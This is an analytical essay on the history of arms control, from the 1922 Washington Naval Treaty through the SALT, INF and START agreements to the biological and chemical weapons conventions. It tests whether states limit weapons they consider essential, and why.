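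## Whether the battleships and missiles limited by treaty were essential

In November 1921 the United States could afford to outbuild every other navy. Its secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, instead opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the naval powers stop building battleships and scrap many they already had. Congress had little desire for a naval race, so the offer is compatible with the view that powers seek limits that favour them. But it led to the Washington Naval Treaty, the best candidate for a limit on a weapon that major powers valued highly and could not replace.

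### What the navies gave up

The treaty limited capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more thinly armoured battlecruisers. The figures below come from the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924). The last column counts ships in service, under construction and planned.

| Country | Capital ships (total tons) | Aircraft carriers (total tons) | Capital ships to scrap first |
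|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 135,000 | 28 |
| British Empire | 525,000 | 135,000 | 24 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 81,000 | 24 |
| France | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |
| Italy | 175,000 | 60,000 | None |

The American, British and Japanese totals were in the ratio 5:5:3. No new battleship could displace more than 35,000 tons or carry guns with a bore over 16 inches. The parties also agreed not to start any new battleships until November 1931, except for two British ships and a few for France and Italy. The United States could finish two battleships already under construction.

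Scrapping was quick and hard to reverse. The three largest navies had six months to strip the guns and ammunition from the listed ships and eighteen months to sink the ships or break them up. Each navy could keep one ship for target practice.

The sacrifice was smaller than the list of ships makes it look. Of the 28 American ships, 15 were between 13 and 20 years old. The other 13 were unfinished, though most of them were much larger than anything in the American fleet. Japan gave up ten ships in service, six under construction and eight that existed only as plans. Each country could also convert two of the ships it was giving up into aircraft carriers. Tight budgets were already slowing construction, as Péczeli notes, so the navies would probably have cancelled some of the new ships anyway.

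The pause in battleship building nevertheless changed what navies did. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, signed in London in 1930, extended the pause to the end of 1936 (text at NavWeaps). After Britain began its two permitted ships in December 1922, Britain, the United States and Japan did not start another battleship for fourteen years, although all three had been building many before the conference. This was a deep limit by the standard that Downs and colleagues propose, which compares a treaty with earlier plans.

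The treaty also partly restricted development. It stopped Britain and Japan from building the battleships with 18-inch guns that both had designed, but naval architects could still design such ships, and engineers could still work on guns and armour.

### Whether anything could replace a battleship

Governments in 1922 clearly thought they needed battleships. American bombers had sunk a surrendered German battleship in a test the previous summer, but the Joint Board, which advised the American army and navy, studied the results and concluded that the battleship was still the backbone of the fleet. The treaty also scheduled replacements up to 1942, by which time Britain and the United States were each to have 15 modern battleships and Japan nine. Governments are unlikely to have planned replacements that far ahead for a weapon they expected to do without.

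Aircraft carriers eventually took over the battleship's role, but few people in 1922 could have counted on that. The treaty classed every carrier then in service or under construction as "experimental" so that navies could replace it at any age. According to the U.S. Navy's history of the period, navies had used most of their battleship allowance but hardly any of their carrier allowance, so carriers had the most room to grow. The treaty therefore probably helped create the battleship's replacement. Carriers do not count as a substitute, however, if a substitute has to be ready when a government accepts the limit.

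Cruisers were available, and the 1922 treaty did not limit their number. Navies soon built many at the treaty's maximum of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Cruisers could scout, protect merchant ships and raid an enemy's trade, but they could not survive a fight with a battleship. The negotiators had set the size and gun limits so that nobody could build a battleship and call it a cruiser.

Submarines, which the 1922 treaty also left unlimited, were a more serious threat. The treaty let navies add up to 3,000 tons to each old battleship to protect it against submarines and aircraft. However, although a submarine could sink a battleship, it could not do a battleship's job of shielding an invasion fleet or driving enemy warships from a stretch of sea.

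Navies shifted money into the ships they could still build. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the treaties reduced spending on large warships for over a decade while other kinds of arming continued. On the no-substitute view, navies could tolerate the limit because they could build these other ships.

The London treaty of 1930 is hard to explain this way, because Britain, the United States and Japan also accepted caps on their total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, including 52,700 tons of submarines each. If they had tolerated the limit on battleships only because they could build other warships freely, we would expect them to have refused to limit those as well. Defenders of the no-substitute view can reply that armies and air forces remained unlimited, but neither could do most of a fleet's work in the middle of the Pacific.

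A better explanation for why the limit was bearable is that a battleship's main job was to defeat other battleships, so each navy needed fewer when its rivals had fewer. Ten ships against six is much the same contest as twenty against twelve. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led Japan's delegation, saw that cuts would also shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat to Japan. A country can therefore need a weapon less when its rivals limit theirs, even if nothing can replace that weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not consider this possibility.

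This works only if the parties can agree on a ratio. Many naval planners assumed that a fleet's fighting strength grew with the square of its size. On that assumption, a Japanese fleet 60 per cent as large as the American one would have only 36 per cent of its strength, and one 70 per cent as large would have 49 per cent. Many Japanese officers insisted on 70 per cent for this reason. Japan accepted 60 only as part of the trade over Pacific bases that Maurer cites as an example of mutual advantage.

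The case still fits poorly with the no-substitute view, because three major powers sharply limited a weapon they considered essential even though they had no ready replacement for it. But each kept a large battle fleet and expected to modernise it.

### Counting ships without inspectors

No inspectors visited any shipyard, and the navies did not think inspections were necessary. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and Britain's Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long. A French delegate doubted that anyone could start one without the world knowing. The United States also feared that inspections would show Japan too much about American defences in the Philippines.

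The treaty required each country to tell the others when it authorised a replacement ship, when it laid the keel and how large the ship would be. Spies and naval attachés could then check these declarations. Coe and Vaynman are therefore not quite right to say that the treaty had no provision for cooperative monitoring.

Battleships were therefore both essential and easy to monitor. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts an agreement in such a case, and the powers reached one.

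A country could count a rival's battleships reliably but could not be sure how good they were. The Admiralty admitted that spies could not detect a small excess in a ship's tonnage, but thought that a small excess would hardly matter. Japan and Italy did build cruisers heavier than the treaty limit of 10,000 tons. After the limits lapsed, Japan built the battleship *Yamato* behind screens, and American intelligence badly underestimated the ship, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns.

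The treaty ran until the end of 1936, and any party could end it then by giving two years' notice. Japan gave notice in December 1934, after Britain and the United States refused to let it have a fleet as large as theirs. Coe and Vaynman attribute the system's collapse to political changes in Japan and Germany. Monitoring played no part in it, and battleships had become no harder to watch or replace. Japan's government no longer accepted the ratio, which again fits the view that states leave treaties that stop serving them.

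Britain, the United States and France signed one more treaty in London in 1936. It limited the size of ships but not their number, and had escape clauses in case other countries built larger ships. In 1938 they raised the limit on battleships from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. CNAS lists the interwar naval limits among those that collapsed, but the limits had held back the three largest navies for over a decade. They had clear rules and few parties, two features that CNAS thinks help an agreement last.

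### The freeze that failed and the limit that followed

Nuclear missiles mattered even more to their owners than battleships had. In 1964 the United States proposed that the superpowers freeze their missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels and allow extensive inspections on each other's territory, but the Soviet Union refused.

American officials privately disliked the inspections too, according to the appendix to Coe and Vaynman's article. They worried that Soviet inspectors would learn how American warheads worked and how the warheads would get past Soviet defences. But they concluded that without such inspections they could not tell whether the Soviet Union was complying.

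Eight years later the two countries signed the SALT I interim agreement, which froze their launchers for long-range missiles at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. It provided for no inspections. Coe and Vaynman credit the agreement to better satellites, which could count silos and submarines reliably. Satellites could not count the missiles themselves, so the negotiators limited launchers.

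The comparison is weaker evidence for the importance of satellites than it looks. American satellites had photographed Soviet missile sites since 1960, four years before the freeze proposal, so satellites could explain the change only if their pictures had improved and confidence in them had grown.

The military balance had also shifted. In 1964 the United States had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and Coe and Vaynman acknowledge in a footnote that a freeze would have left the Soviet Union behind. By 1972 the Soviet Union had caught up. A freeze at current numbers protects whoever is ahead, so the American offer and the Soviet refusal in 1964 are what we would expect if governments seek limits for advantage. Because satellites and parity arrived in the same few years, these two cases cannot show which mattered more.

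### Why one more warhead added little

Emery-Xu and colleagues instead argue that the superpowers could limit such an important weapon because extra warheads added little once each side could retaliate.

Pentagon estimates from the late 1960s show that the returns from additional warheads diminished quickly. If 100 one-megaton warheads reached the Soviet Union, they would destroy about 59 per cent of its industry. Four hundred would destroy about 76 per cent, and 800 about 77 per cent. The share of the population killed would still rise, from about 30 per cent with 400 warheads to 39 per cent with 800, but a Soviet leader willing to accept the first figure was unlikely to be deterred by the second.

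A government needs enough warheads for several hundred to survive a surprise attack. If it wants 400 to survive and expects to lose three-quarters of its force, it needs 1,600. Each additional warhead up to that number strengthens deterrence, but any beyond it mostly add the ability to hit the same targets again. A cap of 2,000 would therefore have almost no effect on the government's security, while a cap of 200 could endanger its survival.

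Leaders understood this logic at the time. In January 1967 President Johnson wrote secretly to Kosygin about the pressure to build missile defences and more weapons to penetrate Soviet ones. Perkovich's *No Losers* quotes Johnson's warning that both countries would incur "colossal costs" without making their people much safer. The letter opened the way to the talks that produced SALT I.

Diminishing returns applied to the number of warheads much more than to their quality. Consider an attack on a missile silo. Let r be the distance within which a warhead would destroy the silo, and m the median distance by which warheads miss. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is then

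P = 1 − 0.5^((r/m)²)

If r and m are equal, one warhead has a 50 per cent chance of destroying a silo and two have a 75 per cent chance. Halving the median miss raises the chance for a single warhead to about 94 per cent, which would otherwise take four warheads. Doubling accuracy therefore helped an attack on silos as much as quadrupling the number of warheads. Better accuracy could also make numbers important again, because a side that expected to lose more of its missiles in a first strike would need more to begin with.

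SALT I left this kind of competition open. According to Cameron, Schelling complained in 1985 that arms control had "gone off the tracks". Negotiators had argued over numbers while engineers improved accuracy and readiness and put more warheads on each missile. Cameron thinks the United States wanted some of these improvements to reassure its allies, who might otherwise have built their own nuclear weapons.

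Domestic bargaining also encouraged spending on weapons that treaties did not limit. Perkovich argues that presidents usually have to fund such weapons to win military leaders' support for a treaty. In early 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the administration was using the SALT talks to press Congress for large increases in arms spending. The superpowers accepted a limit where more weapons brought little benefit and kept competing where the benefit was larger.

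### Abolishing a class of missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished a whole class of ground-launched missiles rather than capping their number, and it banned the parties from producing or flight-testing them. By mid-1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The idea of a complete ban came from American officials who may not have expected it to succeed. According to Perkovich, the Pentagon official Richard Perle persuaded President Reagan to propose it in November 1981, partly because Congress was more willing to pay for new weapons if the administration appeared to seek arms control. Six years later Mikhail Gorbachev surprised Washington by agreeing.

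Satellites alone could not police the ban, because these missiles were on launchers that could move at night. The Reagan administration demanded inspections "anytime, anywhere" until officials considered what Soviet inspectors might see in the United States, including stealth technology and advanced radar. Some officials called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviet Union inspect a breakfast-cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping inspections altogether.

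In 1986 the United States turned to a narrower scheme. Inspectors would still check the initial declarations at missile bases, watch missiles being destroyed and make some visits at short notice. But they would permanently monitor only one missile plant in each country, from outside its gates.

The Soviet plant had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and would go on making the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. The two were hard to tell apart because they had the same first stage and looked alike in their canisters. American engineers built an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage as a missile left the plant, without opening the canister or revealing much else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes another device, which distinguished the two missiles by the neutrons from their warheads.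 The Soviet Union remained nervous about such equipment and later complained that the scanner's images covered a few centimetres more than the two sides had agreed.

This case best supports Coe and Vaynman's argument. The negotiators had already settled what to ban, and verification was the main issue still in dispute a month before the signing. They agreed once they found a way to check compliance that exposed few other secrets.

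But new technology was only part of the reason. In 1987 Soviet negotiators offered to let inspectors inside the missile factories, which was more than the United States wanted. Some of the Soviet offers were probably bluffs, but Soviet archives show that officials had seriously discussed factory inspections the year before. The change in Soviet attitudes began with the country's new leaders, which fits Vaynman's later use of the treaty as an example of political upheaval.

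The no-substitute view fits the INF Treaty better than it fits the naval treaties. The ban did not cover missiles on ships, submarines or aircraft, and the Soviet Union kept long-range missiles that could hit the European cities its SS-20s had threatened. America's Pershing II was harder to replace, because it could reach targets deep in the western Soviet Union within minutes. But NATO had deployed it largely in response to the SS-20, so it needed the Pershing II much less once the SS-20s were gone. Cuts by rivals had likewise made up for part of the loss of battleships.

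### Fewer warheads, the same capability

The START treaties returned to limiting numbers. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers, under counting rules that left out some bomber weapons. New START, signed in 2010, lowered the warhead limit to 1,550. Both treaties provided for inspections.

According to Perkovich, the arsenals fell from peaks of about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads to roughly 4,000 each. *New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits the treaties with much of the reduction since the Cold War.

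The treaties explain only part of the reduction in nuclear arsenals. By 1990, before START I, the American stockpile had already fallen by almost a third from its 1967 peak. The end of the Cold War then gave both governments other reasons to cut. New START did not limit warheads in storage, so either side could keep spares and load them onto its missiles later.

Throughout these cuts, each country kept the ability to destroy the other. This is the main difference between capping a weapon and giving up a capability. A government that accepts a cap has to decide how many weapons are enough, but it doesn't have to find a substitute, as it would if it gave the weapon up. Neither country needed a substitute under the START treaties, because 1,550 warheads could do what 10,000 had done. The treaties show that major powers will limit the quantity of a technology they consider essential, but they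 provide no evidence about whether a major power would give one up.

START therefore does not contradict Emery-Xu and colleagues. Those who see restraint as common still think the treaties matter, because limits on numbers made the competition less expensive and more predictable, even though both countries kept the weapon.

### How the missile limits ended

The INF Treaty lasted 31 years. Russia deployed a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty prohibited, and the United States withdrew in August 2019. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements, while the United States has tended to withdraw from them.

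The military balance had changed too. China, which the treaty did not bind, had built a large force of intermediate-range missiles, and American officials complained that the United States could not match it. Perkovich thinks Russia may also have come to see the treaty as unfairly balanced. In 2024 the United States sent a launcher for the type of missile the treaty had banned to the Philippines, and Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Both countries again had uses for a weapon they had once been willing to do without.

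New START broke down more gradually. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed (PBS News, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*). Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would still respect the limits. The two sides then had to rely mostly on their own satellites and spies. The United States reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*).

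In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but did not take up the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026). When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, Trump called for a new and "modernized" one. He wants China to take part, but Beijing has refused, according to PBS News' *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*. Liang reports that a Chinese diplomat nevertheless urged Washington to respond positively to the Russian offer. China would have benefited from the offer because it limited China's two larger rivals without restricting China's own build-up.

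Afterward, the Kremlin's spokesman said there was an understanding that both sides would act responsibly and start negotiations as soon as possible, RFE/RL reported. But the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations that month. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, both countries seemed ready to deploy more weapons even if they reached a political understanding.

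China's build-up also weakens the argument from diminishing returns, which assumes a fixed set of targets and one main rival. Perkovich explains that American planners now want to be able to deter Russia and China at the same time, and to defeat both if deterrence fails. Every silo China builds gives them another target. If they needed 400 surviving warheads for each rival and still expected to lose three-quarters of their force, they would want 3,200 warheads instead of 1,600, and a cap of 2,000 that had barely limited them would now be a serious constraint. Russia would probably respond to an American build-up with one of its own.

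The period after New START is therefore a useful test of how much the treaty restrained the United States and Russia. If they stay near 1,550 deployed warheads each for years without a treaty, the limit probably restrained them little. If they quickly deploy their spare warheads, the treaty was restraining them more than the argument from diminishing returns implies.

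## Whether states gave up biological and chemical weapons because they had better ones

The nuclear treaties left each superpower able to destroy the other. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 go further. They forbid members to develop or keep any biological or chemical weapons, and all the major powers have joined both. If Emery-Xu and colleagues and Trager are right that nuclear powers could give up these weapons because they had better ones, we would expect governments to have reasoned this way before they signed.

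### One review, two decisions

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced germ weapons but kept chemical ones. Both decisions came from a single review, so they show how the same government, with the same nuclear arsenal, judged two different weapons. This comparison draws on the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), a secret options paper finished two weeks earlier, and the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), which recorded Nixon's decisions.

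| | Germ weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Slow, because the disease must incubate | Mostly fast |
| Quantity needed | A small amount could infect hundreds of square miles | Much more |
| American stock | No large stock of dry agent; eight aircraft spray devices | About 30,000 tons, including 13,000 of old-fashioned mustard gas |
| Yearly budget | $36 million | $172 million, including tear gas and herbicides |
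| Could nuclear weapons deter an enemy from using them? | Officials raised little doubt | Officials disagreed |
| Decision | Renounced, except for defensive research | Kept for deterrence and retaliation |

Germ weapons had not failed in trials. In 1965, American jets sprayed live germs over tugboats carrying caged monkeys in the Pacific. According to the options paper, tests up to then suggested the agents were controllable in any use short of a strategic attack, provided that commanders left large safety zones. The paper also listed possible uses for germs that sicken without killing, such as weakening defenders before a landing from the sea.

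The objections to germ weapons were that nobody could be sure how far an attack would spread and that some diseases would travel beyond the people first infected. No country had an effective defence against a large attack, so an outbreak could harm the attacker's own side. The United States also did not appear to need lethal germ weapons to deter a germ attack. British analysts had likewise seen little deterrent value in germ weapons compared with the megaton bomb, and Britain had abandoned its own programme.

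The options paper also warned that germ weapons were cheap. A state with limited modern industry could make crude ones, partly by adapting existing pharmaceutical plants. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the White House, argued that the United States had more to fear from such weapons held by others than it could gain from its own. This argument appeals to advantage, but it also depends on having a substitute, since a ban on a cheap weapon favours the countries that can afford a better one.

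The officials could not agree about gas. Some thought that nuclear weapons were enough to deter a gas attack, and that the nuclear threat would be more credible if the United States had no gas. Others replied that a nuclear response might be too dangerous and a conventional one too weak. They added that replying with gas would force enemy troops to wear the same clumsy protective clothing as American troops, and they named no other weapon that would do this. Nixon kept the gas. Britain, which had a far smaller nuclear arsenal, had given up its own gas in the 1950s.

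The no-substitute view explains Nixon's two decisions well, because hydrogen bombs could do the main job of a germ arsenal but not every job of a chemical one. However, the germ arsenal had eight spray devices and was hardly essential, so giving it up does not show what the United States would have done with a weapon it valued highly.

### A convention without inspectors

Negotiators had discussed germ and chemical weapons together since the Second World War without reaching agreement. In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty on germ weapons alone, which helped to end the deadlock, according to the United Nations' disarmament office, UNODA. The Soviet Union and most other countries at the Geneva talks objected to separating the two, but Moscow changed its position in 1971. The separation let governments ban germ weapons, which they could more easily give up, and postpone the harder ban on chemical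 weapons, which took another 21 years.

Britain deliberately left inspections out of its draft. In the UK Parliament's *Geneva disarmament committee draft treaty*, a minister explained that inspections would have to be so intrusive that many states would refuse them, and would still not guarantee that nobody was making germ weapons in secret. The draft instead let members complain to the United Nations, which could investigate. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, told Congress that American and Soviet negotiators had deleted on-site verification from the British text, but the minister's answer and the American options paper both contradict this. Leitenberg is right that the final treaty dropped a British ban on research. The treaty covers the development of weapons but allows laboratories to study dangerous germs for defence.

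Nixon (1969) publicly endorsed the aims of the British draft. The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group had warned that the United States could not detect violations by its own means. But it reasoned that if the country was limiting itself to research anyway, accepting other countries' promises would not make it less safe. This reasoning is strong evidence that having a substitute makes undetected cheating tolerable. The officials also worried that accepting one unverifiable ban would make it harder to refuse the next.

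The United States destroyed its germ stocks in 1971 and 1972, before the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, so the convention required little further action. It was not why Nixon ended the program, though it may have kept later presidents from restarting it.

### Why Moscow built more

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. According to Leitenberg, the programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, and its reserve plants could have begun producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. By 1990 it had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

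The Soviet Union also had hydrogen bombs. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that by the late 1960s most of the defence ministry's highest officials thought nuclear weapons far surpassed chemical and biological ones. The biological weapons programme had lost support, and some officials saw no need for it.

Two men helped to reverse this. Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the germ programme, wanted to save it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, promoted new genetic engineering techniques that might produce antibiotic-resistant plague. He also wanted money for Soviet biology, which had fallen far behind after Stalin and Khrushchev suppressed genetics. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas admits that the remark may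 be apocryphal.

On one reading of this history, Moscow saw value in germ weapons even though it had nuclear ones, contrary to the substitute argument. Former Soviet weapons scientists described several possible uses to Leitenberg and Zilinskas. Germs could kill Americans who had survived a nuclear war, or destroy crops and livestock during a long war. They could sicken the defenders of a port and leave its docks intact, which a nuclear bomb could not do. They might also offset China's much larger population in a war along the border.

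This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The scientists were not cleared to see war plans, and Zilinskas calls their accounts educated conjecture. The Soviet delivery systems were sprays and small bombs carried by aircraft, which could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. In 1990, after almost two decades of work on engineered strains, the stockpiles still contained only ordinary ones. Some influential people clearly expected germ weapons to do things that nuclear weapons could not, but that does not show that the General Staff considered germ weapons essential.

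The other reading is that a ban without monitoring did not restrain the Soviet Union. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret among the main reasons the Soviets decided to go ahead with it. Western governments did not learn its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989.

The worked example for Coe and Vaynman's model shows how these two readings fit together. A deal over the slower weapon, worth 12 to the state that built it, needed about a 16 per cent chance that cheating would be detected. With no chance of detection, a deal survives only if the weapon is worth less than about 6. Even that assumes the rival finds out once the weapon exists. If the state can hide the finished weapon too, as Moscow did, it risks losing nothing by cheating, and a weapon worth only a little more than 2 is enough to tempt it to cheat. Without monitoring, Soviet leaders had reason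 to cheat as long as they thought germ weapons were worth the money, even if they didn't think them essential.

Inspections might have prevented the programme, but Moscow was unlikely to agree to them. Its 1969 draft treaty, which covered chemical and germ weapons, relied on each state to police itself. Gorbachev, who had accepted American inspectors at a missile plant, repeatedly denied that the germ programme existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. As many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British officials pressed him and his foreign minister to close it. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed, and Russia promised access to its military laboratories. Talks on that access had broken down by 1996, and the laboratories stayed closed.

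Soviet suspicion of the United States may also have played a part. The KGB told Soviet germ scientists in compulsory briefings that the Americans were still developing germ weapons. American intelligence had encouraged this belief. To mislead Soviet planners, it used a double agent to report a secret germ programme even after Nixon had ended the real one, and did not stop until 1971. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's suggestion that this may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be true, since the false reports might have led the Soviet Union to expand a programme it would have pursued anyway.

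Opening laboratories to visitors could not prove that a weapons programme had ended either, because the work might continue somewhere else. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured American germ-warfare laboratories that were being converted to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial.

### The inspections that Washington refused

The Soviet revelations persuaded many members that the convention needed verification. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol under which states would declare relevant laboratories and plants, receive visits and submit to investigations of suspected violations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose its biological defence work and its companies' secrets.

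Inspections for biological weapons would expose a lot and detect little, which is an unusually bad form of the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. The substitute argument helps explain why Washington could refuse them, since it did not depend on germ weapons and could threaten an attacker in other ways. But it does not explain why the United States had accepted inspections of its chemical industry only four years earlier. A better explanation is that militarily useful amounts of gas require tons of material and large plants, while a state can grow a germ weapon from a tiny sample in a laboratory that looks like any other.

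### Restraint without a nuclear substitute

The major powers had large stocks of gas when they entered the Second World War or acquired them soon after, but they did not use gas in battle against enemies who could reply in kind. Nuclear weapons cannot explain this restraint, because no country had them until 1945. Fear of retaliation explains it better. According to UNODA, the reservations that several states attached to the Geneva Protocol had turned it into a promise not to use the banned weapons first. In 1938 the Soviet defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said that his country would keep to the ban but was "fully prepared" to use such weapons against an enemy who broke it. Roosevelt made a similar promise and threat in 1943.

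The exceptions fit this explanation, because none of the victims could retaliate in kind. Italy gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s, Japan gassed Chinese troops, and Egypt gassed royalists in Yemen in the 1960s.

Gas was also less decisive than its reputation suggested. With warning, training and equipment, troops could protect themselves fairly well, though masks and suits slowed them down. If an army used gas and the enemy replied in kind, its own troops would be slowed too. Both sides therefore lost little if neither used it. Like battleships, which were mainly for fighting other battleships, gas stockpiles drew much of their value from deterring the enemy's gas.

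This restraint applied only to use. The warring states kept their stocks, which helped maintain the restraint. Giving up the stocks was harder than not using them, because a state that disarmed honestly could no longer retaliate in kind against one that had cheated.

### What replaced gas

The evidence that nuclear weapons had made gas redundant is mixed. Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet general who had worked on war plans, said after the Cold War that chemical weapons lost their significance once nuclear weapons arrived. He added that the Soviet Union could not concede superiority in chemical weapons and kept thousands of tons for retaliation. But in 1969 the American Interdepartmental Political-Military Group reported good indications that, in a general nuclear war, about a third of the warheads for Soviet short-range missiles and rockets would be chemical. Planners who thought gas redundant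 would be unlikely to give it so many warheads. American intelligence may have been wrong, since Zilinskas says that Soviet deception led American officials to exaggerate the threat.

The United States was equally ambivalent about chemical weapons. If NATO's divisions had shared the American gas shells in Europe in 1969, each would have had about five tons, less than the estimated eight tons it needed each day. The United States had stopped making gas by then, but in 1987 it began producing new shells that made gas in flight by mixing two safer chemicals.

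In May 1991, President George H.W. Bush promised that the United States would give up gas even for retaliation once a global ban came into force. The United States had just used conventional weapons to defeat Iraq, which had a large chemical arsenal. Precise bombs and missiles could now do much of what gas had done on the battlefield, but they were only part of the reason the country needed gas less. The Soviet threat to Western Europe was also fading, and if the ban worked, it would largely remove the need to deter an enemy's gas.

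The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. Members must declare their weapons and the plants that made them, and inspectors watch them being destroyed. Inspectors also visit commercial plants that handle listed chemicals, because many ingredients of nerve agents have peaceful uses. A member can demand a short-notice inspection of another member, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. During such an inspection, the host may protect unrelated secrets, for example by covering equipment or switching off computers.

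Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Russia finished destroying its declared stock, the largest, in 2017. The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after the final deadline, which completed the destruction of all declared stocks. The chemical ban was a much deeper limit for the United States than the germ ban had been. Both countries destroyed, under inspection, weapons they had spent decades building.

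However, states may not declare all their chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and international investigators later found that its forces had used sarin again in 2017. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denied. Nuclear weapons can't replace a nerve agent for an assassination, which takes only a few grams. Inspectors can follow thousands of tons of gas through a destruction plant, but they have little chance of finding an amount that small.

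### How much was moral aversion?

Moral aversion cannot explain why Germany did not use gas in battle, since it was using poison gas to murder people in its camps. Aversion explains American restraint somewhat better. By 1945 Japan had little ability to gas American forces, yet Roosevelt did not approve proposals to use gas against Japanese island garrisons. Aversion may not have been the only reason, because Japan could still have retaliated against China.

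The biological weapons that Nixon renounced in 1969 included some meant to sicken people without killing them. Officials thought these might sometimes be more humane than conventional weapons, and called them the only American means of disabling an enemy for several days, so the United States had no ready substitute. The first objection they listed was that such weapons had doubtful value for deterrence or retaliation. They also warned that most countries, including most American allies, would consider first use illegal. World opinion therefore mattered, but the weapons were of modest value.

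In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (October 2025), Cross and Carus, two specialists on germ warfare, argue that states have avoided germ weapons mainly because the weapons are not much use, and only secondarily out of aversion. They say this also makes bans easy to sign. They count only about two dozen national programmes since 1900 and one large-scale use in war, by Japan in China. The number of programmes running at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s, after the Biological Weapons Convention had come into force. In their view, the norm against germ weapons cannot be the main restraint, because it has been challenged more in recent years without any increase in programmes.

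Their evidence does not separate the two causes as clearly as they suggest. They infer low value partly from the fact that states hardly ever use the weapons, but fear of retaliation or disgrace could produce the same record. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, yet few people conclude that nuclear weapons are useless. They also stress that small germ programmes are almost impossible to detect, so their count of programmes is uncertain. Almost every government that had such a programme hid it, so governments evidently expected to suffer consequences if caught.

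Aversion to these weapons seems to have made it more politically damaging to use them or admit to having them. There is little sign that aversion led any major power to give up these weapons while it still thought them important.

### Whether germ weapons are still worth so little

The 1969 judgement was based on the biology of the time. Germs acted slowly, and an attacker could not control where they spread. A state that could make a disease easier to aim, or protect its own people from it, would have less reason for restraint. Ovchinnikov offered the Soviet leadership roughly these capabilities.

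Cross and Carus consider a biological arms race highly unlikely. They argue that new science does not by itself create a military need, and that a useful weapon still requires money, organisation and practical experience. The Soviet programme had all three, yet genetic engineering had not changed its stockpile by 1990, which supports their argument. They also think COVID-19 made governments warier of releasing anything contagious.

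They call the effect of AI on the threat unproven, and quote Cambridge researchers who expect AI to help most with design, while real-world testing remains a serious obstacle. AI has advanced quickly since they wrote, so the evidence on design may already be out of date. Physical testing is more likely to still be an obstacle.

Their argument is also limited to attacks for which a state can deny responsibility. They expect states to value germs and toxins for assassination, sabotage and secret attacks on crops or livestock, and nuclear weapons are unsuited to any of these. The old judgement therefore never applied well to secret attacks, though it still looks sound for open war between major powers. By their account, the American government's 2025 compliance report concluded that Russia and North Korea still had offensive programmes.

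### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

Having nuclear weapons was clearly not enough to make states give up biological and chemical ones. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons when it expanded its biological weapons programme, and the United States kept chemical weapons for more than twenty years after Nixon renounced biological ones.

It is harder to say whether a substitute was necessary. The United States gave up its non-lethal germ weapons even though nothing else it owned in 1969 could do quite what they did. Gas lost much of its purpose because rivals agreed to disarm together, and no single weapon replaced it. These cases count against a strict version of the no-substitute view, which holds that states give up a weapon only when something else can already do every job it does. They do not refute the claim made by Emery-Xu and colleagues, which concerns powerful weapons,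 because the non-lethal germs were marginal and by 1991 conventional weapons could do most of what gas did in battle.

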